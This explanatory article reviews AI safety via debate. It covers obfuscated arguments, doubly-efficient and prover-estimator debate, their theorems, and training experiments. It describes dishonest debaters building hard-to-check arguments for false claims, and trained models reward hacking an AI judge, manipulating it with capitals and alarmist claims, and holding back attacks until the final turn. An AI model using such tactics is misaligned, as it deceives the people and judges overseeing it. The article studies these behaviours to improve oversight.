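Barnes and Christiano also use formal logic to give a way to argue for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely and claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

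The debater can then split each claim in a similar way. To defend A, the debater picks another statement, B, that is 50% likely to be true, and claims "if B, then A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 statements. If the original claim is false, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater has any reason to suspect one more than another.

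The problem arose when people debated physics questions, such as one about icebergs. The questions were hard for the judges, who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they were studying. The debater repeatedly chose a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. After enough of these choices, either the claim left to defend was true, or the debater had enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

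The researchers saw no easy way to find the flaw in these arguments except to examine every statement. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and *Writeup*, an account of the project's earlier stages, says that most of the debates took place within the team. Their work shows that people can construct such arguments, but not how often another expert would miss the flaw.

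### The same objection to a true argument

An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument can only say that one of the steps must be wrong, but not which one. The judge cannot simply accept this objection, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell the true argument from the false one, because every step in the true argument will pass and so will 1,023 of the 1,024 steps in the false one. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 973 of them. If there were time for that many checks, the debaters could write out the entire argument and have someone check every step.

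Asking the debaters for probabilities does not solve the problem either. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees of subclaims. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already around 30 statements, and the debaters' largest disagreement about a bottom-level statement was between nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

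Bob could instead argue that Alice has chosen steps whose mistakes nobody would notice. This may work for RSA-2048, since mathematicians can check the proof behind the fast test much more easily than they can search for factors. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect the factoring example itself to defeat debate. The physics arguments are harder to expose this way. An expert may distrust an approach after solving many similar problems, but a judge without that experience cannot check the expert's intuition.

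They had already found rules against several other tricks. For example, Bob can question a saved copy of Alice that does not know which branch the debate later took, so Alice cannot easily change the meaning of an earlier statement. Bob can also contest whether the subclaims support the main claim, which addresses the kind of gap that Ought's judges overlooked. Neither rule helps when every statement is clear and every set of subclaims supports its claim.

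Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust a long argument only if following branches at random would expose any flaw it had. The argument must either be fairly small or remain correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Five years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described obfuscated arguments as an active research problem, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to them as one of its argument's requirements.

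### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to drop the recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, Alice writes out every step of the argument in a form a human could judge. Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, explains that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater uses far more. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Obfuscation fails because every step is simple enough for Bob to check by predicting what the human would say.

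An argument written out in full can be too long. Suppose an AI system has learned shortcuts that let it answer a question in 1,000 steps, but justifying each shortcut to a human takes another 1,000. Alice, one of two debaters, would have to write a million steps. With one level of recursion, she could write the 1,000 shortcuts and expand only the one that Bob, her opponent, picks, for a total of 2,000 steps. But she could then include shortcuts that neither debater can check, and Bob might have to ask for all 1,000 expansions to find the false one.

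The post also considers letting Bob test whether Alice knows the answers. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. Bob knows the answer, so a wrong reply would show that Alice cannot judge claims of this kind. The test question must look like those in the debate, or Alice could treat it differently. Bob must also be able to create a question together with its answer, which is not always possible. For cryptocurrency mining puzzles, for example, producing a suitable puzzle with its solution is itself hard.

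### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2025, prover-estimator debate, and published a corrected version in July 2026. Bob no longer has to find a flaw. Instead, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
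2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split, as well as one for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
5. At the bottom, Alice says whether Bob's last probability is too low, too high or about right. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, and the human judges it.

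Alice's average payoff at each level is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". At the bottom level, the new probability is the human's verdict, 1 for true or 0 for false. The weight is 1 at the bottom and shrinks by a factor of ρ, which the designers choose, with each level up. Alice also receives an opening payoff equal to the probability Bob gave her answer divided by ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

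Suppose the debaters agree that a drug works if at least two of three studies are sound. Suppose also that all three are sound. There is one level of splitting and ρ is 2, so the opening payoff is at most 1/4 and the weight for the split is 1/2. Alice truthfully says the drug works.

| Bob's strategy | Opening | After the split | After the verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
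| Says 40%, then stays consistent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Says 40%, then tells the truth | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |

In both the second and third rows, Bob would have done better to tell the truth. In the second row, he has to claim a 60% probability that at least two studies are unsound. He can hide this best by spreading it evenly over the three possible pairs, which gives each study a 40% probability of being unsound. Alice picks any study and says that Bob's 60% probability that it is sound is too low. The human finds the study sound, and Alice gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the third row, Bob's probability for the drug jumps from 40% to 100% after the split, which gives Alice 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

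Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten steps that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%, so Alice's opening payoff is zero. After the split, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which is consistent with 0% for the claim and gives each step a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks a step and says "too low", the human finds it true nine times out of ten and Alice gains 0.1. Otherwise, Alice loses 0.9. Alice's average gain is zero, so Bob no longer has to locate the flaw to deny Alice a reward.

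### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all ten steps are true, but Bob gives the claim a 40% probability and says there is a 60% chance that one unknown step is false. Each step then has a 94% probability. Alice gains 0.1 at the start, nothing after the split, and 0.06 when the human finds a step true. Her total is 0.16, but she would gain 0.25 if Bob were honest, so Bob does better by casting doubt on a true claim.

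Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a reward for true claims only if the argument is stable. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them into a verdict on the main claim. A split is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε > 0 and every random list of answers z′ in which each answer differs from the correct one with probability at most ε:

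P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε

With the three sound studies, the verdict changes only if two fail together, and the smallest ρ that works is 1.5. The drug argument is therefore stable enough for a debate with ρ = 2. The ten-step argument needs ρ = 10, the value given by the union bound. If the whole debate used ρ = 10, Bob would no longer benefit from his tactic, but an honest Alice's reward would fall from 1/4 to 1/100. With six levels, her reward would be one in ten million, too small to be much use in training.

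Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be more stable. If two-thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, a single mistake among the 50 changes the verdict, so ρ is 50. Stability depends on how far the supporting evidence exceeds what the verdict requires, as well as on the rule for combining the evidence.

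The first version of the main theorem had an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one answer given others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (each answer's overall chance). Three of the revised paper's authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

If each of the three studies has at most a 10% chance of being unsound, whatever happens to the others, two or more will be unsound at most 2.8% of the time. If the 10% limit applies only to each study's overall chance, Bob can claim that in 15% of cases two of the three, chosen at random, are both unsound. Each study is then unsound 10% of the time overall, but when one is unsound, each of the others has a 50% chance of being unsound too.

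The debate carries forward only the marginal probability of the subclaim that Alice picks. Bob can therefore be badly wrong about how failures are correlated while each probability that Alice can challenge is only slightly wrong. A definition based on conditional probabilities excludes such cases and can make an argument look more stable than it is. The corrected definition includes them, so fewer arguments count as stable.

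### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem has two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and every split that might come up must be ρ-stable. If each condition fails for at most a share γ of questions, then for at least 1 − 2γ of them an honest Alice has an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

This holds against any Bob, however powerful. If Bob lies for several rounds, Alice may fall behind, but Bob must eventually contradict an earlier estimate or the human's verdict, and the weights make the later payoffs large enough to make up for her earlier losses.

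The soundness theorem requires neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob that limits Alice's average payoff across all questions to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

An Alice that always answers wrongly earns at most η on average, where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. This holds even if she uses unstable arguments whose flaws nobody can find. But without stability, an honest Alice has no guaranteed reward, so true claims may be rejected. The bound also applies only to the average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice may still win a particular debate.

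Together, the theorems give a guarantee for training in which Alice settles on a strategy, Bob responds nearly as well as possible, and Alice could not gain much by switching to another strategy. If each condition fails for at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, Alice will answer more than 1 − 5ε of them correctly. If we want to guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and six levels, each condition can fail on only about one question in 1.6 million.

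The proof constructs Bob by looking for any way in which Alice could tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. Each time it finds one, it uses Alice's own judgement to correct the probabilities. If Alice knows which step is false, for instance, Bob can learn it from Alice. The number of corrections is limited, so the resulting Bob needs at most about

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

operations, some of which consult Alice, where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. And η has to be well below the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so the cost also rises quickly with ρ and the number of levels.

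Nobody can carry out this construction, because finding the corrections requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces one.

A more basic objection is that prover-estimator debate does not solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, which was to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that is equally long and fragile. The protocol rewards neither, which is safe but leaves many true claims without support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that these claims are mostly mathematical, in which case a proof checker like Lean could handle the fragile subclaims and debate could handle the empirical ones. It is unknown whether real questions can be divided this neatly.

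Irving, who co-wrote the paper, stressed in an online discussion that the argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that Alice has to know the answers. Without the last requirement, one could make the argument stable by rewriting the problem algebraically to produce any amount of independent evidence, but Alice would have no way to evaluate that evidence.

### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

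Four of the same six researchers published a simpler protocol in October 2026. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how easily mistakes in these answers could change the verdict. If the result is above a threshold ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob needs to understand how the verdict depends on the subclaims, but doesn't need to know which are false.

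Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support a claim, when in fact no majority does. Alice must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, chance of choosing a misdescribed one. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so a single debate with d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, however many times the debate is repeated.

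With ρ = 4 and six levels, about 12,300 debates are enough for a 95% chance of exposing a false answer. That is many debates, but far fewer than the roughly 940 billion statements at the bottom level of the full argument if each split covers 99 papers. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

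The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts without using any knowledge of how people reach them. If the statements at the bottom are all separate questions, such a protocol needs at least 0.9ρ^d verdicts to be right at least 95% of the time, counting those that Bob predicts without asking anyone. For an argument six levels deep, in which each claim rests on ten others that must all be true, ρ is 10 and the minimum is 900,000 verdicts out of a million. Debate of this kind therefore saves few verdicts on a long argument in which every step matters.

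### Experiments on training debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate, based on the original 2025 version. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and used larger commercial models in place of the human judge. The models mostly failed to learn. Bob's accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero.

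In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims drifted from the original question, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level despite having the passage. Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is "structural" and that incentives that are good in theory don't ensure that training will find the intended strategies.

Their experiment is too limited to establish this. They did not measure obfuscation, and they updated Alice only once every five rounds of training, or at most 20 times in a run of 100 rounds, so it is unsurprising that Alice's behaviour hardly changed. They also acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the verdicts noisy.

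Simpler forms of debate have worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind from August 2026. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a language model judged it. When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions soon peaked and fell because Alice was learning to fool the judge. Training with Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that peak and the best result from training on the correct answers.

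Bob also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and claiming catastrophic flaws. In early experiments with no limit on the length of Bob's visible criticism, Alice's accuracy collapsed. The instructions in the paper of the same name (2026) limit this criticism to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that such a limit might also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) reports that Alice, who proposed solutions, improved during training, but a weak judge increasingly rejected her correct solutions because Bob's criticism had become so harsh. In the longer debates, Bob learned to agree with Alice at first and then attack in the final turn, when she could no longer reply. The judge was easy to persuade, so a stable argument would not have been enough to save the correct solutions.

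Two other projects examined when debate helps. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), adding rounds made the judge harder to exploit in settings where exploitation was a problem. However, improving both debaters worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving only one debater, Alice, against a fixed critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was capable enough. In consultancy, a single AI system tries to persuade the judge.

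None of these results shows how often obfuscated arguments would succeed in practice. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, Bob criticised a single solution, and the debate did not branch into subclaims where Alice could hide an error. Irving wrote in the same online discussion that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Guan and Hou suggest testing for it with deep trees of subclaims, hidden flaws, and branches that take very different amounts of work to check, once debaters can be trained reliably on simpler questions.
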